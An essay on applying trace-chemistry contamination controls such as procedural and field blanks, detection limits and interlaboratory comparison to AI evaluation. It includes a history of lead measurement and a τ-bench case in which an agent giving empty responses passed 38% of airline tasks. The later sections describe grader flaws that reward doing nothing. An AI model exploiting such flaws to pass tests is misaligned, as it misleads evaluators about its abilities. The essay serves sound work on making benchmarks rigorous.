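# Procedural blanks and contamination controls from trace chemistry applied to AI evaluation

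## What blanks and laboratory comparisons do, and the parts of an AI evaluation

Trace analysis is the branch of chemistry that measures very small amounts of a substance, often a few parts per million or less, in materials such as water, soil, food, blood and metals. The substance being measured is called the analyte. Alongside the real samples, chemists measure a blank, which is material that contains none of the analyte or as little as possible. This definition follows the *blank material* entry in the IUPAC Gold Book, the dictionary of terms of the International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry. If analyte turns up in the blank anyway, it came from the laboratory or the handling. This is very common at trace levels, because the air, acids, glassware and analyst's skin can supply as much of the analyte as the sample does.

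An AI evaluation is also a measurement. A developer, government institute or university group gives a model tasks and publishes a score, which readers take as a measure of what the model can do or tends to do. That ability or tendency is the analyte. A lot of software sits between the model and the score, and it can raise or lower the score regardless of what the model can do. Evaluators already use a few checks that resemble blanks, such as do-nothing agents, which are programs that take no useful action but are scored like real agents. Chemists have a fuller set of controls, with rules about which fault each one catches and how large a signal must be before it counts.

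### One sample, several sources of copper

Suppose a chemist wants to know how much copper is in a lake. The chemist fills a bottle from a boat, drives it to the laboratory, heats a portion with acid to break down the organic matter, dilutes the result and measures the copper with an instrument. The portion holds 20 nanograms of copper from the lake (a nanogram, ng, is a billionth of a gram). The bottle and the handling on the boat add 2 ng, the acid adds 3, the hot vessel adds 1, and dust from the laboratory air adds 4. The instrument reads 30 ng, and the chemist can't tell from that reading how much of the copper came from the lake.

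The amounts in the example above are invented, but the sources of contamination are common. Mizuike and Pinta (1978), in *General Aspects of Trace Analytical Methods*, sent a questionnaire to about 230 laboratories worldwide. Of the 96 that answered, 93 had found contamination. Nearly two thirds had found it while decomposing the sample (heating it with acid), and just under half while collecting it. Dust from two laboratories contained 0.5% copper. In one experiment they cite, chemists made dry sodium carbonate from a purified solution. It contained 0.037 parts per million of chromium when made in an ordinary laboratory and 0.004 when made under a hood with filtered air.

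Some contamination routes are hard to guess. Chromic acid, once a popular cleaner for laboratory glass, leaves chromium on the surface even after careful rinsing. Mercury vapour in the room can pass through the wall of a polyethylene bottle into the seawater inside. A chemist who only thought through the procedure would probably miss both, so it is worth also measuring what the procedure adds.

### Which blank covers which stage

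No single blank serves every purpose. *Blanks in Method Validation* (Cantwell, 2025), a supplement to the method guide of the European chemists' network Eurachem, classifies blanks by intended use and composition, and describes sampling blanks separately.

A procedural blank goes through the whole analytical procedure exactly as a sample would, usually with water in place of the sample material. For the lake analysis, it starts at the laboratory bench and picks up copper from the acid, the vessel and airborne dust, so it reads 8 ng. A reagent blank contains only the solvents and reagents that would reach the detector, and it reads 3 ng. The 5 ng difference must have come from the vessel and the dust.

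The chemist also needs a field blank, because neither of the other two blanks went to the lake. A field blank is clean water that travels to the site in a capped container, is poured into a clean bottle on the boat just as the samples are, and comes back for storage and analysis. In this example, its result is the full 10 ng. For air samples, the chemist fits a filter into the sampler and leaves the pump off. A transport blank makes the same trip but stays capped, so it picks up only contamination from transport and storage. An equipment blank is rinse water from freshly cleaned sampling gear, and it shows whether any of the last sample is still on the gear.

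A sample blank, also called a matrix blank, is used to measure the effect of the matrix, which is everything in a sample besides the analyte. The matrix can change the detector's signal even when no contamination has occurred. A blank made of pure water can't reveal the effect of the salts and organic matter in lake water, so the chemist would need lake water without copper. Cantwell's examples are human urine free of a particular drug and meat free of hormone residues.

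Material free of the compounds being measured can be hard to find. A pesticide method may look for hundreds of compounds at once, and there may be no food free of them all. Other compounds are so widespread that no blank matrix exists. Chemists may then use material that contains a low, well-known amount of the compound and correct for it, or they may simulate the matrix, for example by dissolving mineral salts in water to imitate seawater.

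A blank also has to affect the equipment in the same way a sample does. *Contamination Control* (2021), a section of a US Food and Drug Administration manual, uses grinding as an example. Water wears the grinder's blades less than solid food does, so a water blank understates the metal they shed. Water can also dissolve metal that food would not, and then the blank overstates the contamination. For plant material, chemists have used blanks of ashless filter paper or cellulose, which at least give the blades something solid to cut.

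Sources use the names of blanks differently. *The Vital Role of Blanks in Sample Preparation* (2018), a column for working chromatographers in LCGC North America, uses "method blank" for a blank that includes the sample matrix. The FDA's method blank is plain reagent water, and Cantwell's procedural blank also omits the matrix. A report of a clean blank therefore means little unless the reader knows what the blank contained.

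The order of measurements also matters because material from one sample can affect the measurement of a later one. This is called carryover, and it can happen when analyte sticks to a surface and comes loose afterwards. To check for it, the chemist runs a solvent blank, which is just the solvent, directly after a strong standard or a sample with added analyte. A solvent blank run first thing in the morning, before any samples, might miss the problem.

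Forensic DNA laboratories rely on a similar control. The OSAC Lexicon, a US glossary of forensic science, describes a *negative control* as reagents that go through the test with no sample. The analyst expects them to produce no result.

### Subtracting the blank

People can measure a blank and then fail to use it. The LCGC column describes a teaching experiment in which students drink tonic water and measure the quinine in their urine. They also collect and analyse a urine sample from before the drink, but often don't use the result.

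The usual thing to do is subtract it. Currie (1995), in *Nomenclature in Evaluation of Analytical Methods Including Detection and Quantification Capabilities*, writes the signal from a simple measurement as

y = B + Ax + e

where y is the signal, B the blank, x the true amount of analyte, A the sensitivity (how much signal each unit of analyte produces) and e random error. Rearranging gives the estimate: subtract the measured blank from the signal and divide by A. If the copper instrument already reads in nanograms, A is 1, and 30 − 10 gives 20 ng, which is right. A chemist who ran only the procedural blank would get 30 − 8 = 22, because the boat's contribution never entered the blank.

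B is a separate term in the equation and isn't multiplied by x, so the contamination has to add a fixed amount, whatever the sample contains. LCGC North America contrasts two cases. If every sample gets the same volume of a slightly dirty solvent, the amount of contaminant is the same each time and subtraction works. If the chemist uses more solvent for larger samples, the contaminant increases along with the analyte, and a single blank value is wrong for nearly all the samples.

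Analyte can also be lost by sticking to a vessel or escaping as vapour, and Mizuike and Pinta warn that loss and contamination may cancel by chance. A procedure that loses 5 ng and adds 5 ng gives the right answer for that one sample, and subtracting the blank makes the answer worse. Mizuike and Pinta recommend measuring losses separately, with a radioactive tracer.

Subtracting a large blank makes the result imprecise. Suppose the sample reads 100 ng and the blank 90 ng, each with an uncertainty of 5%. The difference is 10 ng, and its uncertainty is the square root of 5² + 4.5², or about 6.7 ng, which is about 67% of the result. Mizuike and Pinta add that contamination from sources other than the reagents varies from run to run, so the blank may not match the contamination in a sample processed beside it. Their rule of thumb is that the blank should be at most a tenth of the amount being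 measured.

When it isn't, chemists try to reduce the contamination. Over four years, chemists at the US National Bureau of Standards brought their silver blank down from 970 ± 500 ng to 3 ± 2 ng by using purer acids and clean rooms. They did much the same for lead, which was so common in dust and car exhaust that it could throw a trace measurement off by orders of magnitude. For contamination during sampling, the FDA manual likewise recommends changing the procedure if possible and subtracting the contamination if not.

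### How large a difference counts

Blanks vary, so a sample with no copper will sometimes read higher than its blank. The chemist therefore needs to know how much higher a sample must read before they can claim to have found copper.

Currie's answer treats this as a statistical test. In the paired case the chemist measures one sample and one blank and takes the difference. Write σ for the standard deviation of the blank, its typical spread over repeated measurements. If the sample really contains no analyte, it is just another blank, and its reading has the same spread. Variances add when one subtracts independent quantities, so the difference has variance 2σ² and standard deviation √2 × σ. In a normal distribution 5% of values lie more than 1.645 standard deviations above the mean. A chemist who accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm therefore sets

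decision threshold = 1.645 × √2 × σ ≈ 2.33σ

and calls the analyte detected when the difference exceeds it.

The detection limit answers another question: how much analyte must *truly* be there for the procedure to find it reliably? A sample whose true content sits exactly at the threshold will fall below it half the time, which is hardly reliable. To bring the misses down to 5% as well, the true amount has to lie another 1.645 × √2 × σ higher:

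detection limit = 2 × 1.645 × √2 × σ ≈ 4.65σ

If repeated blanks for the lake procedure have a standard deviation of 2 ng, the threshold is 4.7 ng and the detection limit is 9.3 ng. A sample that reads 13 ng against a blank of 10 ng differs by 3 ng, which is below the threshold, so the chemist reports copper as not detected. A sample that reads 16 ng differs by 6 ng, which is above the threshold, so copper is detected even though 6 ng is below the detection limit. Professionals confuse the two, and Ellison (2019), in *The edge of reason*, a brief for the Analytical Methods Committee of Britain's Royal Society of Chemistry, has to point out that the limit of detection is not the criterion for detection.

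Detection-limit terms used to be much less consistent. According to *Limits for Qualitative Detection and Quantitative Determination*, a short history from the US standards institute NIST, a 1968 paper by Currie applied eight published methods for calculating the detection limit to one simple radioactivity count, and the results differed by a factor of nearly 1,000. One older practice set both the threshold and the detection limit at three standard deviations, which produces very few false alarms but misses half of all samples at the supposed limit.

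The formulas assume normally distributed errors and a spread that stays the same between zero and the detection limit. If the chemist knows the average blank very well from many measurements, the √2 drops out, and the figures become 1.645σ and 3.29σ. If the chemist estimates the spread from only five blanks, the multiplier of 1.645 in the threshold rises to 2.132. Few laboratories know σ well, since estimating a standard deviation to within 10% takes about 50 observations.

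The σ also has to come from blanks that went through the whole procedure. Currie says the most serious pitfall in the subject is inadequate attention to the size and variability of the overall blank, because an instrument can be very steady while contamination from the beakers and the air varies. Ellison adds that most texts use the spread within a single session. If most of the variation is from day to day, a detection limit calculated that way may be far too low.

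If the ± figures for the silver blanks are standard deviations, a paired detection limit falls from about 2,300 ng to about 9 ng because the blanks vary less. Subtracting the old blank, however carefully, would not have lowered the limit.

A result of "not detected" doesn't prove absence, because the procedure may not have been sensitive enough. Currie therefore wants laboratories to report the measured value and its uncertainty even when they detect nothing, and never just a zero.

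### Known amounts and other laboratories

A broken instrument that always reads zero would pass every blank, because blanks only reveal signal that shouldn't be there. To detect missing signal, the chemist needs a sample with a known, nonzero value.

The simplest way to check how much analyte a procedure recovers is to add a known amount, called a spike, and measure how much the result rises. Spike recovery is that rise divided by the amount added. Eurachem/CITAC's *Uncertainty evaluation from precision and recovery data* (2026) calculates it for phosphate in two river samples. The first sample measured 35.21 micrograms per litre before a spike of 30.00 and 66.30 after it, a recovery of 103.6%. The second measured 55.14 before a spike of only 10.00 and 64.02 after it, a recovery of 88.8%. The second spike was too small to distinguish clearly from the phosphate already in the river. Averaging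 the two samples gives a recovery of 96.2% with a standard uncertainty of about 10 percentage points, compared with 1.5 for the first sample alone.

Laboratories don't always demand full recovery. EU rules for pesticide residues in food accept an average between 70% and 120%.

A good spike recovery does not rule out contamination. Contamination that adds a fixed amount is present both before and after the spike, so it cancels in the subtraction. The lake sample reads 30 ng of copper, and after a 30 ng spike it reads 60 ng. Recovery is 100%, even though a third of the original reading came from the bottle, the acid, the vessel and the dust. Blanks and spike recoveries therefore cannot substitute for each other.

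A reference material is a stable, uniform substance whose properties are known well enough to check a method. Eurachem/CITAC's *Quality in Analytical Chemistry* (2026) gives dried milk powder with a known vitamin C content as one example. A certified reference material comes with documents that give the values and their uncertainties. The material should resemble the routine samples as closely as possible, since a method that works well on a clean solution may work badly on milk. Within one measurement, a laboratory may use a given reference material to calibrate the instrument or to check the result, but not both, because a method adjusted to give the right answer on a material will naturally give the right answer when checked against it.

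According to the guide, the accepted level for routine work is one such control in every 20 samples. For complex procedures, it is not unusual for a fifth of the samples to be controls, and occasionally half are.

All of this happens inside one laboratory, which can be consistently wrong. Repeatability is the agreement between results when the same operator measures the same material with the same method and equipment over a short time, and it is the best precision the laboratory can achieve. Reproducibility is the agreement when different laboratories, with their own operators and equipment, apply the same method to the same material. The IUPAC Gold Book's *measurement reproducibility* entry lists "interlaboratory precision" as another name for it.

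If one laboratory's purified water contains a little copper, every repeat measurement includes it, and the results agree closely even though they are all wrong. When twenty laboratories measure the same material, each has its own water, dust and habits, so the constant error hidden within each laboratory shows up as scatter among their results. Currie considers such interlaboratory comparisons one of the best means of assessing accuracy, provided the average over all laboratories is unbiased. If all twenty buy their acid from one supplier, they may share an error that the comparison doesn't reveal.

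Organisers of these comparisons usually give each participant a z-score:

z = (laboratory's result − assigned value) / standard deviation set for the comparison

If the assigned value is 20 ng and the standard deviation is 2 ng, a laboratory that reports 27 ng gets a z-score of 3.5. By convention, a score between −2 and 2 is satisfactory, and a score below −3 or above 3 requires action. The assigned value may come from a reference method or from the participants' consensus. If it comes from consensus, the z-score measures agreement with the other laboratories, which is weaker evidence that the result is correct.

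Analysts can also behave differently when they know they are being tested. Currie notes that a test sample's appearance or arrival date may be enough to alert them, and that they may then take extra care without realising it. Checking everyday work therefore requires test samples that analysts can't recognise.

### The parts of an AI evaluation

An AI evaluation also has stages, which a single hypothetical task can illustrate. A small software library for handling dates gets leap years wrong, and an AI agent has to fix it.

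The model is the trained system. It takes in text and produces text, and it can't open a file on its own. The scaffold consists of the prompts, tools and control loop around the model that turn it into an agent. It puts the bug report and a description of the available tools in a prompt and sends the prompt to the model. The model's reply contains a command, such as one to list the files in a folder. The scaffold extracts the command, runs it, appends the output to the conversation and calls the model again. This repeats until the model's reply marks the job as done or the run reaches a limit on steps.

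The commands run in the test environment, which is all the files, machines, websites and network the agent can reach during the task. Here it is an isolated copy of an operating system with the faulty library on it, possibly with internet access.

The grader comes last and decides whether the work passes. For the date library, the grader is a set of automatic tests that call the repaired functions and compare the results with the correct ones. Other evaluations use a rule that checks the answer against a key, a second model that reads the output, or a person.

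The harness is the software that runs the evaluation. It picks a task, sets up the environment, starts the agent, stops it when time runs out, gathers the changed files, passes them to the grader and records the result. After a few hundred tasks, it reports the share that passed.

Each stage of an evaluation can wrongly raise or lower the score. The environment might contain a newer copy of the library in which the bug is already fixed, so the agent only has to find it. The grader's tests might not include 29 February, so the library passes before anyone has changed it. If the harness reuses an environment that still contains an earlier run's repair, the effect is close to carryover in the chemical sense. A scaffold that can't handle a stray quotation mark can also discard a correct command, causing a capable model to fail. A change in score that comes from the setup rather than the property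 under test is an evaluation artifact.

The boundary between sample and procedure depends on the question. The scaffold is part of the procedure, and a possible source of error, when the question is what a *model* can do, but it is part of the sample when a company is choosing a finished coding product that includes it. Chemists also have to settle this boundary first, because a detection limit has no meaning until they have specified the whole measurement process.

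### Pairing the controls

The table pairs each chemical control with the closest check in AI evaluation. The pairings are proposals that need to be tested case by case against errors that evaluators have documented.

| Chemical control | Nearest counterpart in an AI evaluation | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Procedural blank | A do-nothing agent run through the full harness | Points that the setup awards for no work |
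| Reagent blank | An empty or fixed answer given straight to the grader | A grader that passes worthless output |
| Sample blank | A normal-looking task with an essential part removed | Answers or scores that don't depend on the question |
| Field blank | A program that only searches the test environment for answers | Solutions left within the agent's reach |
| Solvent blank after a strong sample | A do-nothing agent run straight after a successful one | Carryover between runs |
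| Spike recovery | Reference solutions, supplied by the benchmark's authors, sent through the full harness | Correct work that the setup rejects |
| Reference material | A fixed model with a well-established score | Drift or faults in a new setup |
| Interlaboratory comparison | Several organisations test the same model on the same tasks | Errors peculiar to one organisation's setup |

Some of these comparisons are closer than others. A do-nothing agent is like the water run through the grinder in the FDA manual, which gives the blades nothing to cut. The agent never calls a tool or opens a file, so it can't reveal unearned points that come from using the tools. An agent that takes many random actions would be a harder test of the evaluation, much as cellulose is a harder test of the blades than water.

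Subtracting the blank, as a chemist would, can understate the share of tasks a model solves. Suppose a do-nothing agent passes 20 of 100 tasks and a model passes 60. Subtraction gives 40%, but if the model also passed those 20, it solved 40 of the remaining 80, which is 50%. Subtraction works for stray copper because it adds to the copper from the lake, whereas a task that passes without any work can't pass again when the model solves it. More generally, if a share b of the tasks passes without any work and the model solves a share p of the rest, the score is b + (1 − b)p, and the evaluator should solve that for p. Evaluators also have a better option that chemists lack, which is to look up which 20 tasks the do-nothing agent passed and repair or remove them.

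An evaluator also cannot use the detection-limit formula unchanged. A do-nothing agent usually gets the same score on every run, so the standard deviation of its scores is zero, and the formula would count any improvement, however small, as a detection. The evaluator instead has to estimate the variation that comes from the model, which may answer differently each time, and from the choice of tasks.

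Training-data contamination, a well-known problem, falls outside most of the table. It occurs when test items appear in the model's training data. Chemists use "contamination" for what gets into a sample during collection and analysis, but here the sample is the model, and the answers were in it before the evaluation began. If someone had tipped copper sulphate into the lake a week before sampling, every blank would come back clean and the reading of the bottle would be correct, but it would be a poor guide to the lake's natural copper.

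A model that has memorised the repair to the date library poses a similar problem. The do-nothing agent fails and the reference solution passes, as they should. The grader is right to accept the model's repair, since the repair works, and other organisations that run the same tasks will find the same high score. The mistake is to infer from that score that the model is skilled at fixing bugs. Something like a true sample blank would expose the mistake, but it would have to be a model with the same memories and none of the skill, which nobody can supply. Evaluators can avoid the problem by using new tasks written after the model's training ended.

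Training-data contamination and evaluation artifacts differ in when the answer reached the model. A repair that was in the training data is contamination. If the agent downloaded the same repair from the same website during the test, it is an evaluation artifact, and an inspection of the test environment could have found it.

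## Lead: a trace measurement wrong by orders of magnitude

For much of the twentieth century, chemists measuring the lead in a fish or a lake often contaminated their samples with lead from elsewhere. Car exhaust had spread lead from petrol through city air and dust, and solder, paint and laboratory reagents contained it too. Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), did more than anyone to expose the error. In the 1950s he had worked out the age of the Earth from lead isotopes, which required measuring very small amounts of lead without contamination.

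In a 1974 talk, printed in the National Bureau of Standards' *Accuracy in Trace Analysis* (1976), Patterson and his colleague Dorothy Settle argued that most laboratories could not reliably measure lead in water at 1 nanogram per gram (ng/g, or one part per billion), or in plants, animals and food at 1,000 ng/g. The instruments were sensitive enough, and some could measure a few hundredths of a nanogram. But an investigator's hands, clothes and equipment could easily put thousands of nanograms on a tissue sample in the field, and exhaust fumes could add thousands more on the drive back.

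### Lake water collected by helicopter

One team measured lead in about 170 lakes in California's High Sierra and found an average of 0.3 ng/g, the most reliable figure then available. Caltech chemists sampled streams in the same region and found 0.015 ng/g, twenty times lower. The first team had collected its water by bucket from a hovering helicopter that burned leaded fuel. Patterson and Settle estimated that the helicopter gave off about 3 grams of lead during each stop and that roughly 3,000 ng of it ended up in the sample. The 3.8-litre sample would have held only 57 ng at the Caltech concentration.

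Both teams also measured potassium, calcium and strontium, and their results for those metals did not conflict. A general fault in the first team's method would probably have shifted the results for all four metals, whereas a helicopter adds mainly lead. This comparison is limited because many of the first team's figures for the other metals were upper limits or were near its method's detection limit.

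Laboratory blanks would not have detected contamination from the helicopter. A field blank might have, if someone had opened a bottle of clean water under the rotor and poured it into the bucket.

Patterson had made a similar mistake himself. The usual figure for lead in deep ocean water was about 0.03 ng/g, and the 1974 talk cites his own earlier work for it. He and Settle now suspected that this figure was more than ten times too high. The sampler had been clean when it left the deck, but it had gone down through the dirty water around the ship. They described a new sampler with its inlet sealed in a bath of pure water. At depth the bath would pull away, and a pleated Teflon bag would fill while the device was still sinking into undisturbed water. For *Lead concentrations in the northeast Pacific* (1981), Schaule and Patterson collected deep water between Hawaii and California with a sampler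 protected against contamination from the ship.

Contamination is still a problem. Notes at BCO-DMO, an oceanographic data repository, flag a set of lead results from a later research cruise as untrustworthy because the sampler had contaminated the water.

### A laboratory built to keep lead out

The clean laboratory that Patterson and Settle described passed its air supply through a coarse filter, a medium filter, activated charcoal to remove gaseous lead compounds, and a fine paper filter. Fans blew in more air than the fume hoods drew out, so any leaks ran outwards. Pressure was highest in the room where staff weighed samples, and it fell from room to room towards the corridor.

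Staff changed their shoes in an entry room, put on coats and caps, washed their hands and wore plastic gloves for nearly every task. Once a week they flooded the floors with distilled water to wash away hair, skin and lint, which contained metal.

Containers took more than a week to prepare. A Teflon bottle spent three days full of concentrated nitric acid in a hot acid bath, then one day full of hot, very dilute acid, and another five days with a fresh filling of dilute acid. The long second stage was necessary because dilute acid removed another 20 to 40 ng of lead from a two-litre bottle that had already been through the strong acid.

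The chemists also purified their own reagents. Analytical-grade chloroform contained about 50 ng of lead per millilitre. Three distillations reduced that to 0.012 ng, and washing the chloroform with acid before distilling it reduced the lead to 0.002 ng. The Bureau supplied very pure acids, but the Caltech chemists tested every bottle and sent back the bad ones.

Even the filtered air was too dirty for samples that sat evaporating for hours, so evaporation took place in Teflon chambers flushed with filtered nitrogen. Mizuike and Pinta cite a 1958 experiment that shows how much such layers help. Chemists evaporated half a litre of hydrochloric acid over eight days and measured the lead:

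| Where the acid evaporated | Lead found (ng) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary laboratory | 4,070 and 2,320 |
| Evaporation chamber | 1,130 |
| Clean-air laboratory | 440 |
| Evaporation chamber in a clean-air laboratory | 180 and 130 |

The two results from the ordinary laboratory differ by 1,750 ng, about ten times all the lead found with both precautions in place.

Lead from a fish's own skin could also contaminate the muscle sample. Tuna skin holds several thousand nanograms of lead per gram, and the muscle under it holds less than one. Three people therefore dissected each fish while it was half frozen, changed blades after each cut through the skin, and shaved all six sides of the muscle block before analysing it. Burnett tested the shaving on mussels in *The Occurrence and Distribution of Ca, Sr, Ba, and Pb* (1980), a thesis from Patterson's laboratory. Unshaved muscle contained 56 ng/g of lead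 and shaved muscle 25, even though Burnett had prepared both in the clean laboratory.

### A separate blank for every source

Patterson and Settle insisted that a chemist know how much lead came from each reagent, from the air and from the container walls, and also how much lead each step lost. Their worked example starts with a piece of tuna that contains 1 ng of lead. Dissolving it adds 0.19 ng: about 0.07 from nitric acid, 0.04 from perchloric acid, 0.05 from the dish and 0.03 from seven hours of air. A resin column adds 0.6 ng, which brings the contamination to about 0.8. Two chemical extractions add 0.3 ng each, and the final preparation adds 0.01. At three points a tenth of the lead stays behind. The instrument therefore reads

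{[(1 + 0.8) × 0.9 + 0.3] × 0.9 + 0.3} × 0.9 + 0.01 ≈ 1.84 ng

(Patterson and Settle print 1.87, perhaps from less rounded figures.)

The separate contributions add up to 1.41 ng, and a chemist who subtracts that total gets 0.43 ng, less than half the true amount. About 0.30 ng of the contamination never reached the instrument, so the chemist has subtracted too much. The tuna also lost 0.27 ng of its own lead. A procedural blank loses the same share of its lead as the sample at each step, so it would measure 1.11 ng. Subtracting it leaves 0.73 ng, and dividing by the share of lead that survives all three losses (0.9³, or 0.729) gives the true 1 ng.

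Separate blanks are still useful because they show which sources of contamination to reduce. In this example, the resin column supplies more than 40% of the contamination, which a single total would not show. Zief (1980), in *Contamination Control in Trace Element Analysis*, divides the total blank into contributions from the sample, the laboratory, the containers and the reagents, and recommends reducing both their size and their variability.

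Subtracting the blank correctly doesn't help much when the blank is large and unsteady. In a laboratory that took extraordinary precautions, Burnett analysed 5 grams of a Caltech reference tuna that should have contained about 2 ng of lead, and found 4 ng in total. A blank run alongside it measured 2.5 ng, but earlier measurements of the reagents and handling had led him to expect 1.5 ng. The tuna's own lead could therefore have been anything from 1.5 to 2.5 ng, and Burnett warned of errors of up to 50% at such low concentrations.

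Burnett needed less contamination, because a better subtraction formula could not have shown him which blank to trust. The purer acids and clean rooms that reduced the Bureau's silver blank also cut its lead blank from 330 ± 250 ng to 2 ± 1 ng. The old uncertainty of 250 ng was 125 times the total lead in Burnett's sample. This is also a reason to repair an evaluation harness that awards unearned points rather than correct its scores.

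### Canned tuna and its missing comparison

Caltech found about 0.3 ng/g of lead in the muscle of tuna dissected in the clean laboratory, while canned tuna from grocery stores contained 100 to 900 ng/g. *Lead in Albacore* (Settle and Patterson, 1980) reported that canned tuna had 10,000 times the natural concentration of lead and that this contamination had gone undiscovered for decades because of analytical error.

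An invented example shows how a laboratory could miss something so large. Suppose canned tuna contains 500 ng/g of lead and fresh tuna 0.3 ng/g, but contamination in the laboratory adds 400 ng/g to every measurement. The canned tuna measures 900 ng/g and the fresh tuna about 400, so canning seems to have roughly doubled the lead, when it actually increased it by a factor of more than 1,600. The measurement for canned tuna is less than twice the true value, but the one for fresh tuna is more than a thousand times too high, and an accurate measurement of fresh tuna would have shown how much lead canning added.

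Settle and Patterson thought the same error had distorted ideas about people. They estimated that the American diet contained 200 ng/g of lead and prehistoric diets less than 2 ng/g. Typical American skeletons had 500 times the lead concentration found in the bones of Peruvians who had lived 1,800 years earlier in an unpolluted environment. By these figures, the average person was badly contaminated with lead. According to *Lead*, a Caltech article on Patterson's research, the conventional beliefs were that natural and industrial sources contributed about equally to the lead in people's bodies, and that average blood levels were natural and therefore safe.

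They added that biologists had never studied cells at natural lead levels, because the reagents, nutrients and controls used in experiments already contained far more lead. Their suggestion that most Americans might have an unrecognised form of lead poisoning was more speculative, because they inferred it from the size of the exposure.

### What agreement between laboratories is worth

The Bureau had also prepared a dried tuna powder for comparing laboratories, using fish caught at the same time and place as those dissected at Caltech. A cannery supplied the fillets, and a food company freeze-dried, ground and mixed them. Caltech found 400 ng/g of lead in the powder. This is equivalent to 120 ng/g in wet fish, which is 400 times the level in the cleanly dissected muscle. The powder had been sealed in plastic bags, so solder from cans could not explain the lead. Patterson and Settle blamed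 the food company's machinery.

Eleven university laboratories received the powder. Most reported no value for lead, a few reported values that were too high, and a few reported only that it was below 500 ng/g. They couldn't measure lead reliably even in fish that was already heavily contaminated.

Suppose all eleven laboratories had reported 400 ng/g. They would have agreed with one another and with Caltech, and they would have been right about the powder. But their result would still have been wrong by a factor of 400 as a measure of the lead in a living tuna, because the contaminating lead got in before anyone divided up the material. Agreement between laboratories can't reveal an error already present in the material they all received, just as agreement between organisations running the same AI benchmark can't reveal an error in their shared answer key.

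Laboratories can also err in the same direction even when they measure different samples, because contamination always adds lead. Averaging over more laboratories therefore doesn't cancel the errors. If the organisers of an interlaboratory comparison then use the average as the assigned value, the one laboratory with clean blanks looks like the outlier.

Comparisons between laboratories in this period mostly recorded disagreement. Marine chemists circulated standardised seawater samples for lead analysis, with a meeting report in 1974, and had similar trouble with other metals. In the *Report on the ices international intercalibration of mercury in seawater* (1978), fourteen laboratories agreed poorly on natural seawater with little mercury in it and better on seawater with added mercury. Contamination with a little mercury in each laboratory would produce this pattern, but so could poor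 sensitivity.

The International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES) later compared 52 participants' measurements of lead and cadmium in biological tissue. All of them produced comparable results for cadmium at about 1,000 ng/g. For lead, some did not produce comparable results even at 2,000 ng/g, and only a minority did at about 500 ng/g, which is still more than a thousand times the lead level in clean tuna muscle.

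### Why chemists could believe the low values

A low result is not automatically a clean one, because a procedure that loses lead also gives low results. Caltech dealt with this by adding a known amount of one isotope, a technique called isotope dilution. About 52% of natural lead atoms are lead-208 and 22% are lead-207. The chemist mixes a known amount *s* of nearly pure lead-208 into a dissolved sample that contains an unknown amount *x* of natural lead, and measures the ratio *R* of lead-208 to lead-207:

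R = (0.52x + s) / 0.22x, so x = s / (0.22R − 0.52)

If half the lead then sticks to a funnel, both isotopes fall by half and the ratio stays the same, so losses after mixing can't explain a low result. Contamination still counts towards *x*, so the chemist needs blanks as well. Burnett also added a second isotope partway through some analyses to see how much lead came through each extraction, usually 90–95%.

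Geochemists had a further check, which Patterson and Settle considered critical. Uranium decays into lead at a known rate, so stray lead in a crystal can produce a date that conflicts with nuclear physics or with the known ages of other rocks. Over 25 years, those conflicts had forced geochemists to get their blanks right. Chemists measuring lead in fish had no such check, because no physical law fixes how much lead a tuna should contain.

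The low values were also consistent with one another. Burnett reports Caltech results from a mountain ecosystem in lead atoms per million calcium atoms: 280 in rock, 210 in soil moisture, 54 in sedge leaves and 1.4 in voles. Strontium and barium, which organisms handle much as they handle calcium, also fell sharply between rock and vole. Haphazard contamination of a few nanograms could easily have hidden that pattern. Patterson's group both made and interpreted the measurements, so this consistency is not independent confirmation, but other oceanographers came to accept the group's results. Paul and colleagues (2015) credit the group with the first accurate and precise measurements of lead in seawater.

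Acceptance was slow. Patterson published a paper on contaminated and natural lead in the human environment in 1965, and nine years later he and Settle still described unfamiliarity with lead contamination as universal. The geochemists who knew how to avoid it worked in a different field from the people who analysed food and blood. Commercial interests were also involved: Needleman (1998), in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe*, describes an 80-year contest over controlling lead. Kehoe was the lead industry's designated spokesman, and Patterson was on the other side.

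Some critics had reasonable objections. After Patterson and a co-author reported measurements of lead in blood plasma, a published comment, *Plasma Lead Values* (1981), replied that two subjects were too few and that their paper gave no information on the method's reliability.

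## τ-bench: an agent that does nothing and passes

Patterson used blanks to measure how much lead his own laboratory had added to a sample. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, ran a similar check on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks that the company Sierra released in June 2024. Their agent, which only returned empty responses, passed 38% of the airline tasks. An agent built on GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading model when τ-bench appeared, passed about 35%.

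The old result is still worth working through because the chemists' usual correction gives the wrong answer when applied to it, even though GPT-4o is long out of date and Sierra has since revised the tasks.

### How an empty response earns a pass

In each airline task, one model plays a customer and the agent under test plays the airline. The agent has a written policy and tools for looking up customers and for booking, changing and cancelling reservations. In one example, a customer with a basic economy ticket wants to fly to San Francisco instead of Los Angeles on the same day. If the airline can't change the ticket, the customer wants the agent to cancel it and book a new one. The policy forbids changing basic economy tickets, and it forbids cancelling them more than 24 hours after booking. The customer booked at 18:00 yesterday and it is now 15:00, so 21 hours have passed and the agent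 may cancel and rebook.

When the conversation ends, the grader compares the airline's database with the one the correct actions would have produced. For some tasks, it also searches the agent's messages for required text, which can be as short as "4".

Now suppose the customer had booked at 14:00 yesterday. Then 25 hours would have passed, the agent would have to refuse both requests, and the correct final database would be the same as the initial one. τ-bench includes forbidden requests to test whether agents refuse them. But an agent that never replies also leaves the database unchanged, so it passes unless the task requires certain text in the agent's replies.

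Princeton's *Benchmark* page for the original airline set lists 50 tasks, so the empty agent passed 19. It passed 6% of τ-bench's retail tasks. Zhu and colleagues also tried an agent that replied with all the data it could reach, whatever the customer had asked. It passed 40% of the airline tasks, one task more than the empty agent, and 9.6% of the retail tasks, because some of the required texts were bound to appear in the output.

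The empty agent does even better on measures of reliability. Evaluators often report pass^k, the share of tasks an agent passes in all of k attempts. A real agent's pass^k falls as k grows, since it sometimes fails a task it usually passes. The empty agent behaves the same way every time, so its pass^k stays at 38% for any k.

### A negative ability

The correction for pass rates is to solve score = b + (1 − b)p, where b is the do-nothing score and p is the share of the remaining tasks that the model solves. With the τ-bench figures it gives

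p = (0.35 − 0.38) / 0.62 ≈ −0.05

GPT-4o would have solved minus 5% of the tasks that call for some action, which is impossible.

An agent can easily fail τ-bench tasks that it would have passed by doing nothing, so the passes that inaction earns shouldn't be treated like stray copper, which stays in the beaker. For example, if the agent gives in to a persistent customer and cancels a ticket against policy, the database changes and the agent fails the task.

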